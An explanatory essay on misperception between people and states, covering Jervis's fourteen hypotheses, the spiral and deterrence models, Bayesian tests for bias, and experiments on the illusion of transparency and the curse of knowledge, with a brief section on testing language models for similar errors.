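# The illusion of transparency and related misperceptions in people, states and language models

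## Misperception and how it is recognised

A misperception is a false belief about another actor's intentions, knowledge or capabilities, whether or not the evidence made it reasonable. Political scientists apply the word mainly to governments that misjudge one another, and psychologists have studied similar mistakes between individuals. One recurring mistake is the illusion of transparency, in which people overestimate how well others can discern their thoughts, feelings or intentions. For example, a government's leaders may assume that their peaceful intentions are obvious to other countries. People also tend to take others' actions as aimed at themselves, to see rivals as more united than they are, and to interpret new evidence to fit what they already believe. Researchers have recently begun to look for these errors in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

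Much of the work on misperception between states goes back to the American political scientist Robert Jervis. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) observed that to choose a policy, a leader must predict how others will act, which requires an image of them and their intentions. He asked how decision-makers form these images and why the images go wrong. He defined a state's intentions as the ways it feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, which is looser than a plan. Leaders themselves may not know what they would do in a future crisis.

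He drew on laboratory psychology and diplomatic history to propose fourteen hypotheses.

| No. | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 1 | Decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, the more so when the information is ambiguous and their confidence high. |
| 2 | They err more often by being too closed to new information than by being too ready to change their minds. |
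| 3 | Contradictory information is easier to absorb into an old image when it arrives bit by bit than when it arrives all at once. |
| 4 | A misperception is hardest to correct when the actor lacks the relevant concept altogether, and easiest when the actor has the concept but thinks nobody fits it at present. |
| 5 | Misunderstanding is likely when sender and receiver have different concerns and background information. |
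| 6 | People who have spent a long time on a plan or decision tend to think their message about it will be clear. |
| 7 | Actors often do not realize that an action meant to project an image may fail to do so because the action itself does not go as planned. |
| 8 | Decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. |
| 9 | Actors see the behavior of others as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than it is. |
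| 10 | A state tends to take the position of another state's foreign office for that of the whole government. |
| 11 | Actors overestimate their own influence when others do what they want, and blame the other side's internal motives when others do not. |
| 12 | Actors who do not try to conceal their intentions assume that others perceive them accurately. |
| 13 | Actors find it hard to see that issues important to them are not important to others. |
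| 14 | Actors overlook that evidence consistent with their own theory may also be consistent with other theories. |

Jervis supported most of the claims on his list with a historical episode or two, and some with an experiment, but episodes chosen to illustrate a point cannot show how common an error is. He also criticized earlier writers for forgetting that states are not individuals, and his warning that findings from psychology carry over to organizations "only with great care" applies to his own list too.

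Several of the hypotheses match errors that now have names. Hypothesis 12 is the illusion of transparency at the level of states. Hypothesis 6 is close to both that illusion and the curse of knowledge, which is the difficulty people have in setting aside what they know when they judge what a less informed person knows or will do. Hypothesis 1 describes assimilation, which means interpreting new information to fit an existing belief. Hypotheses 9 and 10 concern perceived centralization, which means seeing another actor's behavior as more planned, disciplined and coordinated than it is. Jervis added under hypothesis 11 that an actor harmed by someone else's action is apt to think the harm was its purpose. The corresponding error in individuals is the self-as-target bias, in which people overestimate how much others' actions are aimed at them.

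In 1976 Jervis developed the article into a book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. The leading theories of the time assumed that what happened inside a state made no difference to its behaviour, so he first had to argue that leaders' beliefs deserved study. *Robert Jervis: A Leader in the Study of Leaders*, by Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2022), summarises his reasons: states do not all respond alike to the same external situation, domestic politics explains continuity in policy better than change, and officials' posts did not predict their positions on Berlin, the Korean War or Cuba. Jervis's book then examined the sources of biased perception, including selective learning from history, resistance to changing one's attitudes, and the habit of overrating one's importance as an influence on others or as their target.

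Casler and Yarhi-Milo also list wishful thinking. Jervis was doubtful about it in 1968, because many apparent cases seemed to him to be effects of expectations, and expectations seemed to prevail when they conflicted with desires. He later thought he had emphasised cold cognition too much, and in the retrospective essay *Psychology and Security* he regretted that his 1976 book had followed a psychology which "had banished emotions from human thought". By then he gave more weight to people's need to avoid painful choices. He believed, for example, that in 2002 and early 2003 members of the Bush administration could not bring themselves to see that an occupation of Iraq would probably be long and costly, because that would have exposed the obstacles to a war they felt they needed.

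### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In the spiral model, two actors who each want only security come to fear and threaten each other. One state builds weapons because it feels exposed. Its neighbor sees the weapons but not the motive, and arms in response. The first state's leaders know they meant no harm and assume the neighbor knows it too, so they can find no innocent explanation for its buildup and conclude that it is hostile. The next round of threats makes that conclusion look more justified. If the model is right, reassurance is the remedy and threats make things worse. Charles Osgood, Amitai Etzioni and others applied the idea to the Cold War, drawing partly on L. F. Richardson's mathematical theories of war and partly on psychology.

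In the deterrence model, war comes when an aggressor, a state that wants gains at others' expense, doubts that others will resist. Its opponents may mistakenly reinforce that doubt by underestimating its hostility and offering a compromise, which the aggressor takes as a sign of weakness. The model therefore holds that states keep the peace by being firm, because conciliation makes war more likely. Jervis wrote only of "deterrence"; the label "deterrence model" appears in a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare. According to the handout, states in both models adopt policies that lead to war because they wrongly expect the other side to comply.

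In 1968 Jervis wrote that supporters of the spiral and deterrence models differed over what the Soviet Union wanted, and not really over values, methods or general views of world politics. Those who thought it wanted only to be safe used the spiral model, and those who thought it was expansionist used deterrence. He faulted the spiral theorists in particular for assuming a defensive Soviet Union on little or no evidence. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, still held this view and concluded from it that when intentions are uncertain, a state should look for policies that will not fail disastrously if its guess is wrong. He admitted that nobody had worked out how to do this.

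Observers cannot tell from escalating threats alone which model applies. Tension between the United States and Japan rose through the 1930s and led to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. There was plenty of misreading along the way, but Jervis judged that the exchange mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominance of China and the United States would rather fight than allow it. Historians disagree similarly about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet held that Britain and France magnified a trivial dispute into a war neither wanted, and Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America had been at stake from the beginning. The two readings can sometimes both be right. In his retrospective essay, Jervis pointed out that Japan wanted control of Asian raw materials largely to feel safe in a future war with the West.

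### Being wrong and being biased

A person can reason well and still be wrong. In 1968, Jervis gave an example from vision. A nearby golf ball, a baseball farther off and a basketball farther still can produce the same pattern on the retina of an observer using one eye. An observer who guesses the wrong ball is mistaken, but their perception is not distorted, because the pattern is not enough to identify the ball. Such cases are rare in vision, but Jervis thought they were common in international politics, where clues to intentions come mixed with noise and deception.

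Good luck can also be mistaken for good judgment. Shortly after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as possible to overturn the status quo. He was right, and the military officials who disagreed with him were wrong. He explained that he "knew the Germans better". Jervis (1988) saw no sign that Vansittart had reasoned better or had more evidence than they did, and had earlier said much the same of Churchill and Chamberlain.

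Outcomes are even weaker evidence of misperception when beliefs are probabilities. If an analyst puts the chance that a rival will attack within a year at 90 percent, a year without an attack does not prove the estimate wrong. Behavior can also mislead, because leaders consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Suppose a leader thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that a neighbor is hostile, but that meeting a hostile neighbor unprepared would be ten times as bad as a needless arms race. The expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 if she does not arm and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if she does, so she arms. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from her defense budget would wrongly conclude that she overestimates the threat.

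Jack Levy's *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) separates misperceptions of capabilities from misperceptions of intentions, and treats mistaken expectations about the future as a different variable. Misperceptions of capabilities are easier to recognise because a war tests them, but Levy required more than an incorrect estimate of the military balance. According to his criteria, as quoted by Knowledge Should Be Free (2021), a blog with page-by-page notes on the article, there must also be evidence that leaders were insensitive to the uncertainties, that psychological, institutional or cultural factors distorted their estimates, or that the estimates were grossly inaccurate in a way that chance does not explain.

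Misperceptions of intentions are harder to recognise, because clear and verifiable statements of intent are scarce and many leaders have no settled plan. A state that sees a grand design in an adversary's improvisation has misperceived it. Beliefs about intentions can also change those intentions. If state A wrongly believes that state B is hostile and arms itself, B may become hostile out of fear, and its later conduct will then seem to prove that A was right all along. Levy's answer was to ask whether a belief was accurate during a specified period. He argued that causal inferences are impossible otherwise.

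A misperception that precedes a war did not necessarily cause it. Writing about preemptive strikes, Levy noted that whatever produced the crisis may also have produced both the error and the war, which would make the link between them spurious. The political scientist Arthur Stein had argued that misperception creates conflict only in a narrow range of situations, but Levy replied that narrowly defined situations may still occur often. In 1988, Jervis asked which errors would have had to be corrected to keep the peace. He found none for the Second World War, because Britain and France would have fought Hitler sooner if they had understood him. For 1914, he doubted that the misjudged intentions of July were crucial, but thought that leaders might well have held back if they had foreseen four years of fighting. Misjudging how long a war will last is partly the kind of error that Levy wanted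 to count separately, so whether misperception caused the war in 1914 depends partly on how misperception is defined.

### Three tests for bias

To show that a wrong belief is also biased, an investigator needs a standard to compare it with. The standard can be the truth, what an ideal reasoner would believe, or what an outside observer with the same evidence believes.

Comparing judgments with the truth works best when there are many judgments and the correct answers are known. A single wrong guess may be bad luck. Luck is a poor explanation when guesses miss in the same direction over hundreds of trials, though the guesses may still share a source of misleading evidence. Experimenters can arrange such trials by asking a speaker what a listener will understand and then asking the listener. Historians usually cannot, and Jervis thought that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine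 even afterwards, with every relevant record open.

The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian one, who changes beliefs by exactly the amount that the evidence warrants. Bayes' rule gives that amount. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

H is a hypothesis, such as "the rival is expansionist", and E is a piece of evidence, such as an arms buildup. The prior odds are the odds on H before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of E if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. If an expansionist rival would arm with probability 0.9 and a security-seeking one with probability 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. Multiplying by this ratio moves an observer who began at odds of 1 to 4 (20 percent) to 1.5 to 4 (about 27 percent), and one who began at 4 to 1 (80 percent) to 6 to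 1 (about 86 percent). Both have seen the same buildup and reasoned correctly, but they still disagree widely. Jervis argued, without the formula, that a person who already believes the Russians are aggressive is being logical in suspecting their moves.

The judgment becomes biased when the prior belief influences the likelihood ratio. If the second observer sees the buildup as something hardly anyone but an aggressor would do, and so uses a ratio of 5, the odds rise to 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. The observer has then counted the prior belief twice, once in the starting odds and again in reading the evidence. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief, which is the reasoning behind hypothesis 14. The test is weak where the numbers it needs are missing. An experimenter can supply them by telling participants how often each kind of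 rival arms, but nobody has them for a cabinet in 1914, and a critic who is free to choose the prior can make almost any conclusion look rational.

One way to recognise misperception is to compare the participant's judgement with that of an outside observer who has the same evidence but no part in the dispute. If they judge it differently, the participant's position is a likely cause. Jervis used the idea informally in 1988, when he wrote that states tend to see a threat in moves that "a disinterested observer" would count as at least partly cooperative. Outside the laboratory, participant and observer seldom have the same evidence, since an official has read files that the outsider has not, and a historian knows how events turned out. Agreement between the two proves less than disagreement, because both may be making the same mistake.

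### What is different about language models

These tests work on language models too, but a failed test is harder to interpret. A language model is a program that has learned to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it, mostly written by people. That text includes diplomatic histories, arguments on internet forums and, very probably, many published experiments on human bias. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its output and tasks with checkable results.

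A model works from its context window, the text available to it when it produces its next output. This usually holds its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. The model has no access to anything else, except what it retains from training. An agent is a language model that uses tools or messages to pursue a task, and two agents on the same job often have separate context windows. Many models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before answering. This often helps with multi-step problems, though the written reasoning may not be a full record of what produced the answer.

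If a model overestimates how many readers will catch the sarcasm in a message, as a person might, it may be reproducing how people write about such things or repeating an experimental result from its training text. Post-training may also have favored reassuring answers. Or the model may not separate what is in its context window from what the readers know, which would be closer to the cause of the human error. An agent may leave a vital detail out of a message to another agent simply because nothing in its context window shows what the other's window lacks. Jervis came to believe that some human errors protect people from painful thoughts, but a matching error in a model is not evidence that the model has anything to protect.

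Experiments can separate some of these causes. Researchers can rewrite a famous scenario so that the new version is less likely to be in the model's training data, compare versions of a model before and after post-training, or switch thinking mode on and off. They can also put the missing text into the context window and see whether the error goes away.

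## Overestimating how well others can read one's mind: the experiments

Psychologists have tested for the illusion of transparency in individuals by comparing how well people think others can read them with how well others actually do.

### Liars, tasters and bystanders

Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998) reported three sets of experiments in *The illusion of transparency*. In the first, people told lies to a group and estimated how many of the others would detect them. They thought they were caught about half the time, but they were caught only about a quarter of the time, according to You Are Not So Smart (2010), a popular psychology blog. In the second, people tried to keep a straight face while sampling drinks, one of which tasted foul. They overestimated how visible their disgust was.

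For the third set, Gilovich and his colleagues ran two experiments to explore whether the illusion contributes to bystanders' reluctance to step in during emergencies. A person who smells smoke in a waiting room may try to look calm while she checks how the others are reacting. If she thinks her own alarm shows, she will take the others' calm faces as a sign that they really are calm. If everyone reasons this way, nobody acts. The researchers again found that people overestimated how much of their inner state others could see.

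### Tapping, speaking and writing

People who want to be understood make the same mistake as liars and bystanders who are trying to hide something. The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's doctoral dissertation at Stanford University (1990). Newton gave "tappers" a list of 25 familiar songs and asked them to choose one and tap its rhythm for a listener. Tappers predicted that listeners would name half of the songs, but listeners named 3 out of 120, or 2.5 percent. A tapper hears the tune in her head as she taps, while the listener hears only the taps. Newton never published the dissertation, so most readers know it from other psychologists' summaries.

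Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, studied the question in ordinary speech. In each of 40 pairs, a speaker read aloud sentences with two possible meanings and tried to convey one of them. For example, in "Angela shot the man with the gun", either Angela or the man could have had the gun. The speakers knew in advance that the sentences were ambiguous, but still believed their intonation had made the meaning clear.

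Listeners chose the wrong meaning 39 percent of the time, according to Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, an article from the University of Chicago's news office. The article also says that 46 percent of apparent successes were really misunderstandings. Both figures can be right only if listeners did better on the sentences that speakers thought had failed. The figures would also fit if 46 percent were instead the share of misunderstandings that speakers overlooked, and speakers mistook 12 percent of the successes for failures. In that case speakers expected to be understood about 72 percent of the time (0.61 × 0.88 + 0.39 × 0.46) and were understood 61 percent of the time.

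Speakers made the error more often when the ambiguity was in the grammar than when it was in a single word, such as "letter", which can mean a character or a piece of mail. They seem to have realized that intonation cannot show which kind of letter they mean.

Writing does not convey tone of voice. In *Egocentrism Over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues had students send a partner a series of statements, some sincere and some sarcastic, by voice or e-mail. Senders expected their partners to recognize the intended tone about 78 percent of the time in either medium. Partners did so 73 percent of the time by voice and 56 percent by e-mail, when guessing would give 50 percent. Senders overestimated e-mail far more than speech, presumably because they could still "hear" the sarcasm when they read their own words.

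Lau, Geipel and colleagues, in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, ran a larger, preregistered version, recording their plan before collecting the data. They recruited 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers and sat each pair back to back, so they could communicate only by voice. The speaker said twelve phrases, each with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?" could be a friendly question, an accusation of infidelity, a suspicion that the other person was planning a surprise, or anger at someone half an hour late. Both partners had an incentive to succeed. Speakers thought listeners understood 70 percent of the phrases, but listeners understood 44 percent. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

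Lau and colleagues then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. Speakers estimated that such listeners would understand 50 percent. The Americans understood 35 percent, which was still better than chance because intonation carries some meaning across languages. The researchers concluded that speakers were not sensitive enough to the lack of a shared language. That is only partly convincing, because speakers' estimates were 20 points lower than for listeners who knew Chinese, while actual understanding was only 9 points lower. Speakers allowed more than enough for the language barrier, but their estimates for listeners who knew Chinese were already much too high.

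Such mistakes also occur at work. Lau and colleagues describe a hospital study by Chang and colleagues (2010), who questioned outgoing and incoming junior doctors after patient handovers at shift changes. For 60 percent of the patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the information the outgoing doctor considered most important, although both rated the handover as good.

### Negotiators

Negotiators have to keep judging how much they have revealed. *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations* (Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec, 2003) reports three experiments on these judgments. In the first, 24 Cornell undergraduates played provosts dividing eight social psychologists between two campuses. Each player had a confidential report that gave every psychologist a value from −5 to +5 points, and more points meant a better chance of a prize. After about five minutes, and again at the end, players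 estimated the chance that their partner could name their most and least valuable psychologists. A random guess would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

At the end of the talks, players put the chance that their partners would guess correctly at 72 percent for the most valuable psychologist and 76 percent for the least valuable. The true rates were 58 and 63 percent. Early in the talks the estimates had been close to the truth, at 69 percent against an actual 71 for the most valuable. The later gap for that psychologist arose mainly because partners got worse at guessing, while the players' own estimates hardly moved. This doesn't quite fit the idea that people feel they are revealing more as they talk. Estimates for the least valuable psychologist did climb, from 58 to 76 percent, but twelve pairs are too few to conclude much from the difference.

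The second experiment involved 240 MBA students, whose course had taught them to share some of their preferences. They played Harborco, a six-party exercise about building a seaport, in which one player represents the investors and the other five represent the government, unions and other interests. The investors' representative estimated how many of the other five could tell how important each of five issues was to her. By the final vote, these players overestimated the number for each of their four most important issues, even though they had practiced negotiation and wanted to be understood.

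Van Boven and colleagues also described how the illusion could damage a negotiation. A negotiator who thinks she has already revealed her priorities will hold back more. If the other side does not respond to priorities she believes she has made clear, she may conclude that they are less open than she is, and they may think the same about her. Leigh Thompson had earlier found that negotiators who shared their priorities did better when the two sides' priorities differed. Van Boven and colleagues did not test whether the illusion causes worse agreements, so this remains a prediction.

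### Anchoring and adjustment

Gilovich and his colleagues explained the illusion by anchoring and adjustment, a process Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had proposed for numerical guesses. People start from a first value, the anchor, and move away from it, but usually stop too soon. In the illusion of transparency, the anchor is the person's own experience. A liar who feels her heart pounding knows that others can't feel it, so she lowers her estimate of how obvious her lie is, but not by enough.

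A weighted average expresses the idea:

E = w × A + (1 − w) × T

E is the person's estimate of how many others will read her correctly, A is the anchor and T is the true number. The weight w is the fraction of the distance from A to T that she fails to adjust for. She is accurate if w is 0 and does not adjust from the anchor if w is 1.

Take the negotiators' estimates for their most valuable psychologist. They knew their own preference with certainty, so suppose the anchor was 100 percent. The true figure was 58 and the estimate was 72:

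72 = w × 100 + (1 − w) × 58

w = (72 − 58) / (100 − 58) = 14 / 42 = 1/3

They covered two thirds of the distance and stopped. The same calculation works for the other studies.

| Study | What people estimated | Estimate | Actual | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | Listeners naming a tapped song | 50% | 2.5% | 0.49 |
| Keysar and Henly | Listeners grasping an ambiguous sentence | 72% | 61% | 0.28 |
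| Kruger and colleagues | Partners recognizing tone by voice | 78% | 73% | 0.19 |
| Kruger and colleagues | Partners recognizing tone by e-mail | 78% | 56% | 0.50 |
| Lau and colleagues | Listeners who know the language | 70% | 44% | 0.46 |
| Lau and colleagues | Listeners who do not know it | 50% | 35% | 0.23 |
| Van Boven and colleagues | Partner naming the top preference, early | 69% | 71% | −0.07 |
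| Van Boven and colleagues | Partner naming the top preference, at the end | 72% | 58% | 0.33 |

The weights vary widely, so the formula cannot predict how large the error will be in a new situation. The positive weights also don't support the theory, because any overestimate gives a positive w, whatever its cause. Better evidence comes from changing the anchor or the adjustment and seeing whether the estimate changes too.

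Gilovich and his colleagues had some evidence that people anchor on their own feelings. Brown and Stopa (2006), in *The spotlight effect and the illusion of transparency in social anxiety*, report that the illusion was greatest among people who habitually pay attention to their own inner states. It appeared when people had a strong feeling to start from, as when they lied or drank something foul, but not when they told the truth or drank something pleasant.

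Brown and Stopa's own experiment gave the theory less support. They asked 60 socially anxious students to do a memory task. Half knew they were being filmed and expected experts to judge the tape, which should have increased their attention to themselves. The pressure increased the spotlight effect, in which people overestimate how much others notice their appearance and actions, but made no difference to the illusion of transparency. Jacquie Vorauer and Michael Ross (1999) had found a larger illusion among people who expected someone to evaluate them, so the effect of social pressure on the illusion is unsettled.

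*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar, Van Boven and Gilovich, 2004) examined how people adjust from their own perspective to estimate someone else's. In some of the experiments, people who knew whether a message was sarcastic judged how someone who did not know would interpret it. Their answers stayed closer to their own interpretation when they had to hurry, and moved further from it when they were paid for accuracy. Both results would be expected if people start with their own view and correct it with effort.

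### The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge can affect someone who feels nothing in particular. The name comes from economics. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber asked students to predict companies' earnings from past data. A second group of students, who knew the actual earnings, traded assets whose payoff depended on the first group's predictions. The actual earnings didn't affect the payoff, so traders would have made more money by ignoring them, but they could not fully do so. Market prices were closer to the correct values than individual judgments were, and the researchers estimated that trading cut the bias by about half. They attributed this to the less biased traders having more influence on the price.

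Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, adapted a task that psychologists use to test theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know, believe and want. In their version, a girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container, one of four, and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four. Participants must predict where Vicki will look first when she comes back. Most four-year-olds can handle a simpler version, in which they choose between two containers. Birch and Bloom made the task sensitive enough for adults by asking them to give a probability for each container.

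Some participants learned only that Denise had moved the violin somewhere else. Others learned that it was now in the red container, which stood where the blue one had been. Vicki doesn't know about the move, so what participants knew about the new location should not have affected where they predicted she would look. Participants who did not know the new location put the chance that she would look in the red container at 23 percent, while those told the violin was there put it at 34 percent. A third group learned that the violin was in the purple container, which stood somewhere else, and this knowledge had no clear effect. Birch and Bloom inferred that people's knowledge distorts their predictions mainly when they can find a reason why the other person might act in line with it, such as that Vicki might go back to the same spot.

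Boaz Keysar's director task tests the curse of knowledge in conversation. A participant and a "director" sit on opposite sides of a set of open shelves. Some compartments have a back panel, so only the participant can see what is inside. The director asks the participant to move objects. If there are three candles of different sizes, a panel hides the smallest from the director, and she asks for "the small candle", she must mean the medium-sized one, which is the smaller of the two she can see. Keysar, Barr, Balin and Brauner (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tracked participants' eyes and found that they often looked first at the hidden candle, and sometimes reached for it. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) had participants hide an object in a bag. Many still took the bag when the director's words happened to fit the object, although they knew the director could not know what was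 inside.

Participants in this task have the knowledge they need but fail to use it in time. Keysar thinks listeners begin with everything they can see and only afterwards consult the common ground, which is what both parties know they share. Other psychologists object that the smallest candle fits the words "small candle" better than any other object on the shelves, so it would attract attention even from a listener who was taking the director's view into account. Joy Hanna, Michael Tanenhaus and John Trueswell (2003) used hidden and visible objects that fitted the words equally well. Their listeners favored the visible object from the earliest moments, though they did not ignore the hidden one completely. This suggests that people use common ground early but give it too little weight, which is a milder failing than the one Keysar described.

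### How the two biases differ

People cannot set aside a fact in the curse of knowledge, such as where the violin is, whereas in the illusion of transparency they cannot set aside an experience, such as wanting something badly or struggling not to laugh. Researchers can separate the two by testing an observer who knows the fact but does not have the experience. If the observer overestimates how much others can tell by less than the person in the situation does, the experience probably contributed to that person's overestimate.

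Van Boven and colleagues used this test in their third experiment. Twelve pairs of students negotiated over fifteen psychologists, and for each negotiator an observer read the same confidential instructions and watched the negotiation on video. On average, negotiators estimated a 64 percent chance that their partners would identify their preferences, and observers estimated 56 percent. Partners actually identified them about 47 percent of the time. The observers, who had the negotiators' information but did not negotiate, therefore overestimated by about 9 points, roughly half of the negotiators' 17-point error.

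The division is less clear than it appears from the averages, because among the observers, only those matched to sellers reliably overestimated. Observers could also see the negotiator's face on the video, which the negotiator could not. They may have given lower estimates partly because they saw how little the face revealed.

Experiments have given different results on whether informed observers make the same error. Keysar and Henly played recordings of their speakers to overhearers who knew the intended meanings, and the overhearers did not systematically overestimate how well the speakers were understood. Keysar thought that the effort of speaking makes it hard for speakers to notice how unclear they are. Vorauer and Stephanie-Danielle Claude (1998) asked people to estimate how well others could tell their goals in a joint task, and informed observers gave the same estimates as the participants.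 Van Boven and colleagues pointed out that these participants only exchanged notes with a partner who did not exist, so they had little chance to feel that a blush or a glance had revealed their goals.

Van Boven and his colleagues conceded that the illusion of transparency could be described as a special case of the curse of knowledge, in which the knowledge is richer and more emotional. The distinction is still useful in practice. An uninvolved colleague who has read the file may escape the illusion but is as subject to the curse as anyone, so only a reader who has not seen the file is free of both.

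### Rival explanations

People may simply be overconfident. Someone who has no idea how many listeners will recognize a tune may guess a middling number such as 50 percent, which is far too high when the task is very hard. This could explain a good part of Newton's result, but it does not explain why Keysar and Henly's speakers overestimated how well their sentences had come across while overhearers judging the same sentences did not.

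Listeners' overconfidence is a bigger problem for theories based on private knowledge, because listeners do not know what the speaker meant and so cannot be projecting that knowledge onto anyone. In Lau and colleagues' experiment, the Chinese listeners thought they had understood 85 percent of the phrases, an even larger overestimate than the speakers made. The Americans who knew no Chinese thought they had understood 65 percent. *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) reports that native Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more when the speaker used Spanish than a distant variety of Chinese. Native Mandarin speakers showed the reverse pattern. A feeling of familiarity made listeners more confident than their understanding justified. Some general overconfidence about communication probably affects speakers too, in addition to any effect of their private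 knowledge.

Alternatively, liars may overestimate their chance of being caught because they think lies in general are easy to spot. In one later experiment, people read out true and false memories to an audience, and overestimated both how many listeners would suspect them and how many would correctly identify the liar. In three other experiments, with children, adolescents and undergraduates, players overestimated how many others would believe them when they told the truth but showed no illusion of transparency when they lied. This reverses the 1998 pattern and is evidence against the claim that the illusion requires a strong feeling such as guilt. Results in these games also depended on whether the experimenter asked how many people would think the statement was true or how many would think it was a lie.

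*Do People Know How Others View Them?* (Kenny and DePaulo, 1993) concluded that people judge how others view them mainly from how they view themselves. It reviewed eight studies with 569 participants, including fraternity members, roommates and strangers on mock dates. Each person rated several others and guessed what ratings each had given in return. If people learned how others see them by watching their reactions, they should notice when one person likes them more than another does. Participants mostly thought they made much the same impression on everyone, and they overestimated how far others agreed about them. They were better at knowing how people in general saw them than at telling which particular people saw them differently.

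Kenny and DePaulo measured a different kind of accuracy from the lying and tapping experiments. They used correlations, which show whether people who think they are popular tend to be the popular ones. Everyone could overestimate their popularity by twenty points without changing the correlation. A person may therefore have a fair idea of her general reputation and still misjudge how much her face revealed in a meeting.

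### Replications

The basic finding that speakers overestimate how well listeners understand them has held up well. Lau and colleagues replicated it in a preregistered study with a different language and three times as many pairs as Keysar and Henly used. Other researchers repeated the disgust experiment and found the illusion both in tasters who reacted naturally and in tasters who tried to hide their reactions.

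Birch and Bloom's displacement task has replicated less well. Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven experiments with large samples. The first, a direct replication, found no significant effect. With more participants they found one, but it was less than half the size of the original, which would reduce a difference of 11 percentage points to about 5 or less. *FORRT's The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, a student project, and records it as failed. A student project with a modest sample would often miss an effect as small as Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's, so the two results are compatible.

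A weaker result for Vicki's violin does not undermine the curse of knowledge as a whole. Camerer and his colleagues found the bias when traders had money at stake, and it appears in much of the research on hindsight, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. But the weaker result does mean that adults are usually good at a simple false-belief problem when they have time to think. The large errors occur when people judge how their own words, faces or taps come across.

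### What reduces the error

Warning speakers that a message is ambiguous does little to stop them overestimating how well they are understood. Keysar and Henly's speakers were warned, as were Lau's, and both groups still did it. Closeness can make the overestimation worse. Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010), in *The closeness-communication bias*, found that speakers overestimated their success with ambiguous phrases more when the listener was a friend or spouse than when it was a stranger. In a version of the director task, participants also made more mistakes when the director was a friend. The paper proposed that people overestimate how well they communicate with those they know well, perhaps because they stop checking.

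Telling people about the illusion has helped in one setting, public speaking. Savitsky and Gilovich (2003), in *The illusion of transparency and the alleviation of speech anxiety*, asked students to give a short speech. Students who were told beforehand that their nervousness would show less than they expected gave speeches that both they and their audience rated better. General reassurance that nerves are normal did not have this effect. Van Boven and colleagues suggested that negotiators who knew about the illusion might share more and reach better agreements, but did not test this.

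Another approach is to disrupt the sender's private experience of the message. Kruger and his colleagues asked some senders to read their messages aloud in the wrong tone, so that a sarcastic line sounded sincere, before predicting how others would take them. These senders were less overconfident. Hearing the words in a different tone seems to have made them realize that the text could be read either way.

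Feedback ought to be the most reliable remedy, and ordinary conversation provides plenty of it. None of the speakers in Lau's or Keysar and Henly's experiments could ask a question or correct a misunderstanding, so the error rates probably overstate how often people misunderstand each other face to face. But feedback helps only if it shows what the listener has understood. When speaker and listener shared a language in Lau's experiment, both believed they had succeeded in 61 percent of cases, and they were wrong in about half of those. Confidence was only weakly correlated with accuracy, averaging 0.23 for speakers and 0.17 for listeners. A listener who nods or says "yes, I see" may therefore sincerely confirm a misunderstanding. Asking her to say what she has understood in her own words lets the speaker check it against what he meant.

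## States that assume their peaceful intentions are obvious

Like speakers and negotiators, governments misjudge how well others can read them, but they have fewer chances to discover the mistake. A speaker can ask a listener what she has understood, whereas a rival government that is asked the same question may have reasons not to answer honestly.

Four of Jervis's hypotheses help to explain why a government's message may be misunderstood. Misunderstanding is likely when sender and receiver have different background information (hypothesis 5), and it gets worse when each assumes that the other has the same information. Officials who have worked on a plan for months overrate its clarity (hypothesis 6) because they forget that others don't know what to look for in it. Leaders who are not hiding their intentions tend to overestimate how clearly others see those intentions (hypothesis 12), which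 is the illusion of transparency. Leaders also overlook that others may not care about an issue that is vital to them (hypothesis 13). The diplomat and historian George Kennan thought this helped to explain why the Allies and Russia's new Bolshevik government misunderstood each other in 1918. The Allies were absorbed in the war with Germany and found it preposterous that anyone would put another struggle first.

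Hypothesis 12 draws partly on the British historian Herbert Butterfield, who wrote in 1951 about "Hobbesian fear". The term comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common ruler would fight out of mutual distrust. Butterfield imagined two parties who are afraid of each other. You feel your own fear vividly, he wrote, but you cannot feel the other man's fear of you, or even understand it. You know that you mean him no harm and want only guarantees of your own safety. He cannot see inside your mind, so he can never be as sure of this as you are. The argument describes a curse of knowledge about one's own intentions, because knowing that you mean no harm makes it hard to understand why he is afraid.

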